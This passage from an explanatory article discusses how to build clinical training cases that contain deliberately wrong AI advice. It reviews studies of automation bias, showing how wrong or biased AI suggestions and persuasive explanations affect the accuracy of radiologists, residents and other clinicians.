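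Real output seldom allows that comparison, because systems tend to fail on patients who are also difficult for clinicians. The model in the 2026 sepsis study was trained on data from 21,065 patients. In 6,928 others, its recommendations had better estimated outcomes overall than the clinicians' original decisions, but not among patients with many abnormal results or widely differing treatment options. Sivaraman and colleagues chose their six cases from these harder patients. Always following the model's single recommendation in those cases would have meant choosing an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Selecting hard cases therefore provides many real errors without the need to invent any. But physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment only 47.1% of the time, so a poor decision in these cases doesn't necessarily show that the advice did harm.

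A designer who scripts the AI's advice controls exactly what is wrong with it, but she may write errors that no current system makes. Learners could become good at spotting crude mistakes and still miss the subtler ones in their hospital's software. One compromise is to collect real errors from the tool learners will use, for example from audits, and rebuild them in scripted cases with a correct version of each. The collection would need updating when the tool changes.

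### Choosing which advice is wrong

Some seeded errors are more plausible than others. A clinician might believe an AI that wrongly diagnosed the breathless woman with pneumonia, but not one that diagnosed a broken wrist. In the breast-imaging cases, the wrong risk estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a median of 41.

Supporting material can make an error more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions with and without a language model. When the model's advice included a supporting citation, physicians were more willing to give up wrong answers (relative AI reliance was 77%, versus 34% without a citation), but also much more willing to give up right ones (relative self-reliance was 35%, versus 92%). Part of the difference may come from the questions themselves, but a designer who adds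 a reference to a seeded error should expect the error to be harder to resist.

The AI's stated confidence should vary independently of how plausible its recommendation seems. If every wrong recommendation has a confidence of 55% and every right one 90%, learners can do well by reading only the percentage. Even when a tool's percentages are accurate, one in ten recommendations at 90% will be wrong. A realistic set of cases therefore has more errors at low confidence and a few at high confidence.

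Errors also differ in how much harm they could do. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used a World Health Organization framework to grade bad suggestions as mild, moderate, severe or potentially fatal. A case designer can grade seeded errors the same way.

Finally, case writers decide whether to include a clue that the AI's advice is wrong. The clue may be on the screen beside the advice, several pages into the notes, or in a test that the learner has to order. The further it is from the advice, the more the case tests whether the learner looks for it. A case with no clue can still start a useful discussion, but it should not count towards the learner's score.

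A set of cases should include several kinds of AI error. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a driving-simulator study, warns that people who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become good at handling those and little else. If the AI's only error is missing clots, for example, learners may check for clots but not for other mistakes.

### How many errors to include

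A good tool makes few errors, so measuring how people respond to them takes a long time. Suppose an instructor wants to know how often a learner decides correctly when the advice is wrong, to within 10 percentage points either way with 95% confidence. The standard formula is:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / 0.10²

Here r is the learner's accuracy on wrong advice and n is the number of independent responses to wrong advice. The largest value of n is about 96, when r is 0.5. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the learner must work through about 960 cases to meet 96 errors. At 106 seconds per decision, the median in the 2026 sepsis study, this would take 28 hours. The number of cases falls to 480 if 20% of the advice is wrong, and to 192 if half of it is wrong.

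An instructor who only wants to evaluate the course can pool responses from the whole class. If 24 learners each see four wrong recommendations, they produce 96 responses. These aren't independent, because a learner who defers to the AI once will probably do so again. If the correlation between one learner's responses is 0.2, the 96 provide about as much information as 60 independent responses (96 divided by 1 + 3 × 0.2), and the margin of error grows to about 13 percentage points. The responses also cover only four errors, so a larger class would not show how learners handle other errors.

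Designers therefore add errors, which can make learners too suspicious. When half the recommendations in a set are wrong, learners score better by doubting the tool, but the same doubt would lower their accuracy with a good tool, as the sceptical clinician's scores showed. Such a set may also overstate how well learners catch errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which people detected more automation failures when the automation was less reliable. A learner who catches 70% of the errors in the set may therefore catch fewer on a ward where the tool is nearly always right.

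The simplest correction is for the instructor to tell learners that the set contains far more errors than the real tool makes, and to give them the real rate if she knows it. She can also vary the error rate so that no fixed level of suspicion works for every block of cases. For example, one block of ten cases might contain no wrong recommendations, another one and a third four, without learners being told which block is which.

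Instructors can use a later block of cases with a realistic error rate to check whether the practice has made learners reject right advice. If the AI is wrong in three of 30 new cases, the instructor learns little about how learners handle wrong advice but gets 27 responses to right advice. If learners accepted 95% of the right advice in a similar block before the course and 80% afterwards, the practice has made them too suspicious. These corrections are based on arithmetic and common sense, and a trial would have to show how well each one works with clinicians.

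### Ordering the cases

Experimenters often delay the AI's first error. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which made the system credible, and then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) included no wrong advice in the first ten of 60 decisions so that participants would not form a bad first impression of the AI.

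Delaying the AI's first error matters because failures seem to affect people more than successes do. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether this was its first or second failure. The failures had stronger effects than the time spent working with the aid beforehand. An error in the second case may therefore make a learner cautious for the rest of the session. An error after 15 good recommendations is closer to what a doctor faces when a tool fails after months of reliable use.

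For training, a designer might put the first error early in some sets and late in others. She should avoid spacing the errors regularly, because learners will notice if every fifth recommendation is wrong. Matched cases, such as the woman with the clot and the woman with the old knee injury, should be several cases apart.

### Showing the advice before, alongside or after the learner's answer

Showing the AI's advice alongside the case resembles the way much hospital software works. Showing it before the learner studies the case may influence how she reads everything else. Asking for her answer before showing the advice records her own judgement, but carries the risk of anchoring mentioned earlier.

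*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared showing AI advice at the start of a radiology case with showing it after participants gave a provisional answer. Participants who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first seems to have reduced reliance in general. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not lengthen the task.

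In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared consulting an AI before and after answering a case. The participants were 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and the AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Both groups could see a summary comparing their view with the AI's and could ask the system questions.

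Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Two graders scored each answer on a 19-point rubric without knowing which group it came from. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each of them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
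| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate control group, so the score for conventional resources comes from the AI-second group's first answers. Both groups scored clearly higher than this with AI. The 3.0-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10. The AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons. After physicians in the AI-second group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on those two parts rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

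The AI-second group may not have received an independent second opinion. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not.

Lopez and colleagues found the same tendency in 21 newer and older model versions, using 61 published cases. A model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs before the model was given the expert's reasoning, and in 93.5% afterwards. When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often.

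If the AI system generates its advice after a learner types in a wrong answer, the advice could be wrong in a way that nobody planned. The case designer should therefore generate the advice before any learner responds. She should also save one version for everybody, because the system in the Everett trial sometimes gave different assessments of the same case.

The trial suggests that order makes no large difference to overall scores when the AI is accurate, but it doesn't show which order best protects against wrong advice, because the researchers didn't deliberately add errors to the AI's advice. The AI scored higher than unaided physicians, so anything that made physicians agree with it more often would tend to raise their scores. In practice cases, where an instructor needs to see the learner's thinking, she could reasonably ask for an answer first. In the final test, she could show the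 advice alongside the case if the hospital's software does the same.

The first answer must also use the same patient information as the final one, so that only the advice is new. Lyell and colleagues asked for a provisional diagnosis after a short description of the patient, then showed the X-ray and the advice together. Either could have changed the diagnosis, so they needed cases without advice to separate the effect of the advice from that of the X-ray.

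### What to tell the learners

Putting a false recommendation in a case deceives the learner, at least briefly. Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, argue that withholding or altering information can be ethical under certain conditions. Learners must agree beforehand to treat the simulation as real and to expect surprises, which simulation teachers call a fiction contract. The deception must serve their learning without humiliating them, and the debriefing must explain it. Learners may feel deceived if they discover altered equipment during a scenario or face an unannounced exercise. A false recommendation resembles altered equipment, but learners could also return to work believing that their hospital's tool really made the mistake. The instructor should therefore tell them which advice was scripted.

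Warning people about an AI's errors also changes how they respond. Vicente and Matute had 175 students classify samples of a fictitious tissue by the colour of most of the cells, with help from an AI that was wrong on 10 of 60 samples. They told some students that 20% of its recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. When the advice was wrong, the error rate was 13% in the "20% wrong" group, 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the uninformed group. Only the difference between the "20% wrong" and uninformed groups was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The warning did not appear to reduce accuracy when the advice was right.

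In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut such errors from about 30% to 17%. In a third, warned participants still made more errors than people with no AI. Participants in these experiments could check the advice by comparing two colours, so a warning may reduce errors less in a case where checking means reading four pages of notes.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an older review, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Vicente and Matute's warnings reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, which is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. Experiencing failures in training may add to the effect of a warning. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared people who experienced automation failures in training with people who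 were only told that failures might occur. The people who had experienced failures later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors.

These findings are a reason to tell learners that some of the advice is wrong. The instructor should not give the exact number, because a learner who knows there are four errors can stop checking once she thinks she has found them. The instructor could say, "Some of this advice is wrong, more often than you should expect at work. Rejecting good advice will count against you as much as accepting bad advice." *High-fidelity simulation in healthcare education* advises against rushing the briefing, since a good one reduces anxiety and leaves learners feeling free to make mistakes.

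### Recording answers and planning feedback

The answer form should let learners accept only part of the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the sepsis treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They recorded whether a physician chose the treatment the AI mentioned, a treatment one step away on the grid, or something else.

Cases should ask for diagnosis and management separately. Among residents who put a breast lesion in the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, 19.4% still followed the AI on what to do next. If the form had asked only for the category, they would have appeared to resist the error. Free-text answers need a marking scheme. The graders in the Everett trial had sample answers for the rubric and reconciled any scores that differed by more than two points.

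The designer should write each case's feedback before anyone uses the case. The feedback should include the ground truth, the clue, an explanation of why the AI was right or wrong, and the reasoning expected of the learner. It should cover correct advice as well, because learners who hear only about the errors they missed won't find out which good recommendations they rejected. Feedback can follow each answer during practice but should wait until the end of a test.

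### A set of 20 cases

In this invented set of cases, emergency medicine residents work with a scripted AI tool. They are told in the briefing that it reads vital signs, blood results, ECGs and chest X-rays, but not the written notes or the medication list. The residents give a diagnosis and a next step, see the tool's recommendation, and then give a final answer. Four of the 20 recommendations are wrong.

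| Case | Patient and AI advice | Right answer and clue | Purpose and possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Breathless woman, 61. Pneumonia, 84%. | Clot in the lung. The examination note records a swollen calf. | The learner has a finding that the tool lacks. Potentially fatal. |
| 11 | Man, 34, with chest pain. Heart attack, 93%; open the blocked artery now. | Inflammation around the heart. The pain eases when he leans forward, and the tracing is abnormal in nearly every lead. | High confidence and pressure to act quickly. Moderate: an unnecessary invasive procedure. |
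| 12 | Woman, 79, newly confused. Sepsis risk low, 6%. | Sepsis. She is breathing fast, and a beta-blocker (a heart drug) is keeping her pulse down. | A false all-clear, as practice against omission errors. Potentially fatal. |
| 18 | Woman, 68, with a bladder infection. Give nitrofurantoin, 70%. | Right diagnosis, wrong drug. Today's blood test shows that her kidneys work too poorly for it; the tool used last year's result. | Advice that is only partly wrong. Mild: several more days of infection. |

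Four of the 16 correct recommendations are for patients who resemble those in the cases where the AI is wrong. One has a calf swollen by an old knee injury, and another is a 36-year-old man who really is having a heart attack. The third is a woman on a beta-blocker who is confused after taking a new sleeping tablet and does not have sepsis, and the fourth is a woman with a bladder infection and healthy kidneys. In two more cases, the AI's recommendation is based on something most residents miss, so they have to change their minds to get the answer right. The other ten cases are ordinary. The AI is wrong in both cases 11 and 12 so that nobody can assume the recommendation after an error is safe.

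The instructor scores cases with right advice separately from cases with wrong advice. A resident who follows all the advice gets 100% on the cases with right advice, 0% on those with wrong advice and 80% overall. A resident who decides correctly in 14 of the 16 cases with right advice (87.5%) and two of the four with wrong advice (50%) also gets 80% overall. In case 18, the instructor uses the resident's choice of drug to judge whether the resident caught the error, and marks the diagnosis separately. The instructor also notes the possible harm from each error a resident accepts.

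Each of the four cases with wrong AI advice counts for 25 points of a resident's score on wrong advice, whereas each of the sixteen cases with right advice counts for only 6.25 points of her score on right advice. A resident who would catch half of all wrong recommendations in the long run has a 31% chance of scoring 25% or less on the four cases, and the same chance of scoring 75% or more. The instructor can use her score to help decide what to discuss with her, but it is far too imprecise to be used to pass or fail her.

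After the last case, the group might discuss:

- What did you think was wrong with the woman in case 4 before you saw the panel, and what happened to that idea afterwards?
- In case 11, what would you have lost by taking two more minutes to look at the heart tracing?
- What did "low risk" in case 12 stop you from checking?
- Which part of the advice in case 18 would you keep?
- Which good recommendation did you reject, and what made it look wrong?

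### Drafting cases with language models

Twenty cases with matched partners take a long time to write, and language models can shorten the work. In *Comparative Outcomes of ChatGPT Versus Faculty-Facilitated Simulation Design by Medical Students* (Taniguchi, Myers and colleagues, 2026), students with no design experience used ChatGPT to draft five mannequin scenarios. The scenarios took an average of 37 minutes each, whereas student groups working with teachers had spent months on scenarios about the same topics. Three simulation experts gave the two sets similar overall ratings, but they often disagreed with one another, and five pairs are too few to show that the sets were equally good. The experts gave the debriefing plans the lowest marks in both sets.

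Fluent writing can hide mistakes in cases drafted by AI. The review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* found that experts and students generally considered such cases plausible, but that they usually needed expert revision. Common faults included unrealistic timelines of illness, odd examination findings and stereotyped patients. In one of the studies it covered, students' satisfaction did not match experts' judgements of accuracy and safety. Bantidos and colleagues add that a mistake in an interactive case can change the order and consequences of the learner's decisions as well as a single fact.

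A model can also write the incorrect advice. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, researchers gave GPT-4 a medical textbook and had it write short cases, diagnoses and deliberately incorrect recommendations. They compared the diagnoses with the textbook, and a physician then checked that each recommendation was correct or incorrect as intended. She corrected none of the reference diagnoses. But the textbook was from 2010, so agreement with it did not show that a diagnosis or treatment was up to date.

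Cases with AI advice need this review more than ordinary ones do, because an accidental error can make a recommendation wrong when the designer meant it to be right. In the set of 20, a resident who noticed the error would lose 6.25 points for being correct, and the feedback would teach everyone else to accept the mistake. Before using a case, the designer can ask a clinician who has seen neither the advice nor the answer key to solve it. If the clinician reaches a different answer, the designer has to find out whether the error is in the case or the key.

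## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a supposed AI system, 12 of which were wrong out of 40. The experiment found some of the largest effects of bad advice on clinicians, but it has a weakness that recurs in later work. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the radiologists' average experience with mammograms.

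| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time (a in the earlier formula). When it was wrong, accuracy (r) rose with experience, and the very experienced readers, of whom there were only five, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Across the 40 mammograms, that works out to 61.7% correct for the inexperienced readers and 71.3% for the very experienced ones. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

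The inexperienced readers had some reason to defer, since they gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. But the system was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%. Part of their problem was therefore that they overestimated the system, and an instructor could correct this by showing them its results. They were also more likely than the experienced readers to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies.

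Nobody read the mammograms without the system, so the experiment can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. If these readers would have been right half the time unaided, each effect was about 30 points. If they would have been right 75% of the time, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 55 points and the right ones raised it by only five. Sánchez concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

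### Comparing wrong advice with no advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included the missing comparison. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received up to nine vignettes, with chest X-rays, about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

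The clinicians diagnosed the first two patients without AI. For three of the next six, they saw ratings from a standard AI model, and for the other three they saw ratings from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, one biased model rated pneumonia as more likely in patients over 80, and another rated heart failure as more likely in patients with obesity. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

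| Advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heatmaps, a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times the 2.9 points that a standard model added. If clinicians responded in the same way whatever the mix of cases, a model that gave biased ratings in a share q of cases would change accuracy by 2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q points, which is a net gain if q is below about 20%.

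These losses may look small beside the mammography figures because accuracy here is an average of three judgements per patient. If the bias misled clinicians about only one of the three diseases, an average loss of 11.3 points would mean a loss of about 34 points on that disease. The Hospitalist reports that the loss without heatmaps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. Clinicians also chose the correct treatment less often with a biased model (55.1% of the time) than without AI (70.3%).

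The unaided cases always came first, so fatigue may have contributed to the later errors. It can't explain most of the loss, because accuracy rose with the standard model in the same run of six cases. In the ninth vignette, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague instead of a model. The colleague was always right, but wrong advice from the colleague could have helped show whether people defer to machines in particular.

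### What experience protects against

Experience only partly protected the mammography readers from wrong advice, but in some later studies wrong advice had no visible effect on experienced clinicians. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared ten residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast radiology. The junior residents recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong, compared with 90.7% and 89.3% for the senior residents. In malignant cases, the juniors' accuracy fell from 92% with a right estimate to 48% with a wrong one. This study also had no cases without AI.

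Surprisingly, senior residents resisted wrong advice better than radiologists with over ten years of mammography experience, but the tasks differed. The residents read a written description of each lesion, and someone who knew the BI-RADS criteria could compare it with the AI's estimate. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves. Half of the estimates shown to the residents were wrong, most by a wide margin, which may have made them easier to doubt. The scoring for residents also grouped neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so a small shift towards the AI's answer did not always count as an error.

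Experienced readers have also resisted wrong AI advice about images. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Half of the scans contained a harmless feature that the AI marked as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions. Each experience level had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's advice could have changed the result.

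In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), primary care physicians and medical students judged photographs of eardrums. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy overall. The most experienced physicians were not misled by them and still improved with AI support, which is the pattern a training programme would aim to produce.

Clinicians can also resist wrong advice because they pay little attention to any advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians four real cases each, two with an AI tool and two without. The tool underlined behaviours in a child's notes that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism, counted them and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers chose eight cases, two of which the tool got wrong. Clinicians were right 57% of the time with the tool and 67% without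 it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Trainees made the correct decision 68.75% of the time when the tool was right and never when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training were correct 56.25% of the time when the tool was right and 66.67% when it was wrong. They were no more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, as would be expected if they were largely ignoring the tool. However, the published percentages imply only ten decisions with wrong advice, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. If the trainees had decided by coin toss, all four of their decisions would have been wrong one time in 16.

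A much larger dermatology study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared people with different levels of medical knowledge. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, reports that nearly 800 participants judged skin conditions with an AI tool. When a language model explained the tool's answer, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the answer was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to wrong answers noticeably more than the physicians did.

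Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Likewise, in the radiology experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often. These results seem to conflict with a study in the scoping review by Jackson and colleagues, in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. They can both be true because deferring more raises accuracy when the AI is usually right.

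The review's findings on expertise look just as inconsistent. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. Experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts in five studies, while another five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Each study also defined experts differently, sometimes by years of work and sometimes by specialty.

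Jackson and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to how accurate clinicians are without help. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, while a novice working alone is right 50% of the time and an expert 85%. If both followed every recommendation, the novice would gain 30 percentage points and the expert would lose five. The novice would also accept all of the AI's errors. A study that measured only overall accuracy would find that the AI helped novices most, while a study of wrong advice would find that it misled them. The mammography, breast-imaging and autism studies were too small for the review to include, so they could not have changed its counts.

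### Do explanations expose errors or make them persuasive?

An explanation could help a learner notice a mistake by giving her something to check against the case, but it could also make the mistake more convincing. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 111 medical students who had not begun their main clinical placements. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers randomly assigned 37 students to each of three conditions: no explanation, correct AI explanations, and misleading AI explanations that often used true statements to support a false conclusion.

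Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports that students got 21% of the questions right without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. With misleading explanations, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted. That is about 64% of all answers in that group, compared with 20% in the group without explanations. The effect was larger on the most persuasive items, where 82% of students with misleading explanations chose the promoted option, against 18% of those without. On less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

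Guessing among five options would score 20%, so the students probably knew too little to test any explanation. The 23% score with correct explanations is harder to understand. Students chose the promoted option about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong, so they should have scored far higher if they had followed correct explanations as readily. Perhaps the correct explanations did not point to an answer as plainly as the misleading ones did. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that a plausible false explanation can mislead novices than that a correct one does not help them.

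In their editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note that the students had no supervision and that the task was more like an exam than clinical work. They suggest that fluent, ready-made answers may leave learners with shallower knowledge. That might explain why students learned little from a correct explanation, but not why they didn't choose the answer it supported.

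The researchers in Jabbour's study expected heatmaps to make the AI's errors obvious to clinicians. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that the researchers had trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmap highlighted bones instead of lungs. But heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. To use such a heatmap, a clinician must know what the colours mean, notice that they fall outside the lungs and conclude that the rating is worthless. An instructor could teach each step, though the study doesn't show which one the clinicians missed.

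Written explanations that are easier to read are not necessarily easier to check. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians in the dermatology study performed best when they saw the AI's prediction with no explanation. Participants often found vague or generic rationales more convincing than specific ones. A vague rationale may be persuasive partly because nothing in the case can contradict it. A clinician who sees a ragged border can reject "the border is regular," but would find it hard to refute "the appearance is consistent with a benign lesion."

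In a radiology experiment, more detailed reasoning had the opposite effect. Spitzer (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several ways for a language model to present its diagnosis to physicians. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 7.2% over the diagnosis alone and by 9.7% over a list of possible diagnoses. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the list made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though the format was familiar to them. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because physicians could check each step against the patient's findings and see where the model went wrong.

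Some clinicians can get worse even when average accuracy rises slightly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and then to 88.5% with a heatmap. The heatmap also led them to change some decisions, and 31% of those changes were for the worse.

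Jackson and colleagues also found mixed results. Among 13 studies that measured performance, explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. Three studies found that explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often. Two others found the desired effect, with clinicians trusting the AI less when it explained a wrong answer. In one study, experts who found explanations useful performed worse with them.

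Explanations seem most likely to help when they make specific claims and the reader knows enough to test them. Novices often lack that knowledge, so explanations may do them more harm than good unless they are also taught how to check the claims. An instructor could ask learners to underline each factual claim in an AI's explanation and look for evidence for it in the patient's notes, though none of these studies tested that exercise.

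### When clinicians have doubts but follow the advice

Some clinicians follow wrong advice even though they have noticed that something is wrong. In the breast-imaging study, junior residents' median confidence was 4 out of 5 in correct estimates and 3 in wrong ones. Senior residents' median fell from 5 to 1. The juniors doubted the wrong estimates less, and their recommendations were much less accurate when the estimate was wrong.

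Clinicians in a larger group also often failed to act on their doubts about wrong advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. On a seven-point scale, they trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones. They still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16.5%). They accepted far more of the right recommendations, so they could tell right from wrong advice to some extent. The study had no condition without AI, so we don't know how well they would have done alone.

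Instructors could ask learners to rate their confidence in each answer, to distinguish those who missed the contrary evidence from those who noticed it but deferred to the AI anyway. Those who deferred may need permission to disagree with the AI.

AI can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Teng and colleagues' study, students' confidence on a three-point scale averaged 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that residents reading mammograms sometimes kept the same category after seeing the AI's output but changed how sure they were. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A doctor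 who becomes surer of a wrong answer may be less likely to ask a colleague.

Eye-tracking can show whether people look less carefully when AI is present. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also looked at those cases less often and for less time. These measurements come closer to capturing automation bias in the strict sense than a count of wrong answers does, because they record reduced scrutiny as well as the error. But a mark on a scan draws the eye to a lesion, so readers may have looked less because there was no mark.

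### Artificial errors and low stakes

The main experiments differ in where their advice came from and how often it was wrong. The table leaves out the dermatology study.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the advice | Decisions without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 right | A supposed AI system | None |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases used a biased model | Models trained for the study | Two cases per clinician |
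| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half | Estimates from ChatGPT, adjusted by radiologists where needed | None |
| Leroy and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | A working AI tool | Two cases per clinician |
| Teng and colleagues | None or all, depending on the group | Explanations prepared for the trial | A separate group |

A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a tool that was wrong this often, so these results may not predict how clinicians behave with a more accurate one. Entirely wrong explanations, like those the students read, may also mislead people more than ordinary AI output that mixes right and wrong statements.

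Simulated advice is common in the wider literature. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 12 used systems whose advice the researchers controlled, 36 concerned diagnosis, and only two took place in real clinical settings. The autism study is unusual in using a real tool's mistakes, but it included too few decisions with wrong advice to support strong conclusions about them.

Clinicians might be more careful at work than in these survey experiments, where a mistake can't hurt a patient. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch says that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But clinicians would also be busier at work. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, a time limit made clinicians less accurate without AI, but those with AI relied on it more and were as accurate as colleagues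 who had no limit. This extra reliance is useful if the AI is right, but it makes wrong advice more dangerous. Experiments with unsafe advice in simulated intensive care are closer to real working conditions.

None of the five experiments in the table tested whether anyone learned. Only one study in the scoping review followed clinicians over time, and none examined the effect of giving them feedback on their performance. General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough. The review found that it had either no effect on decisions or a harmful one, and in a separate trial wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken an AI course.

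Jabbour's design would need only a few changes to test training. Researchers could randomly assign half of the clinicians to ten practice vignettes and tell them after each one whether the model had misled them, and why. The other half would diagnose the same patients without AI and learn the right answers. Everyone would then diagnose new patients without feedback, some with a standard model, some with a biased one and some with no model. The practice would have worked if the first group lost less accuracy to the biased model than the second and still gained as much from the standard one.

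## What repeated practice teaches

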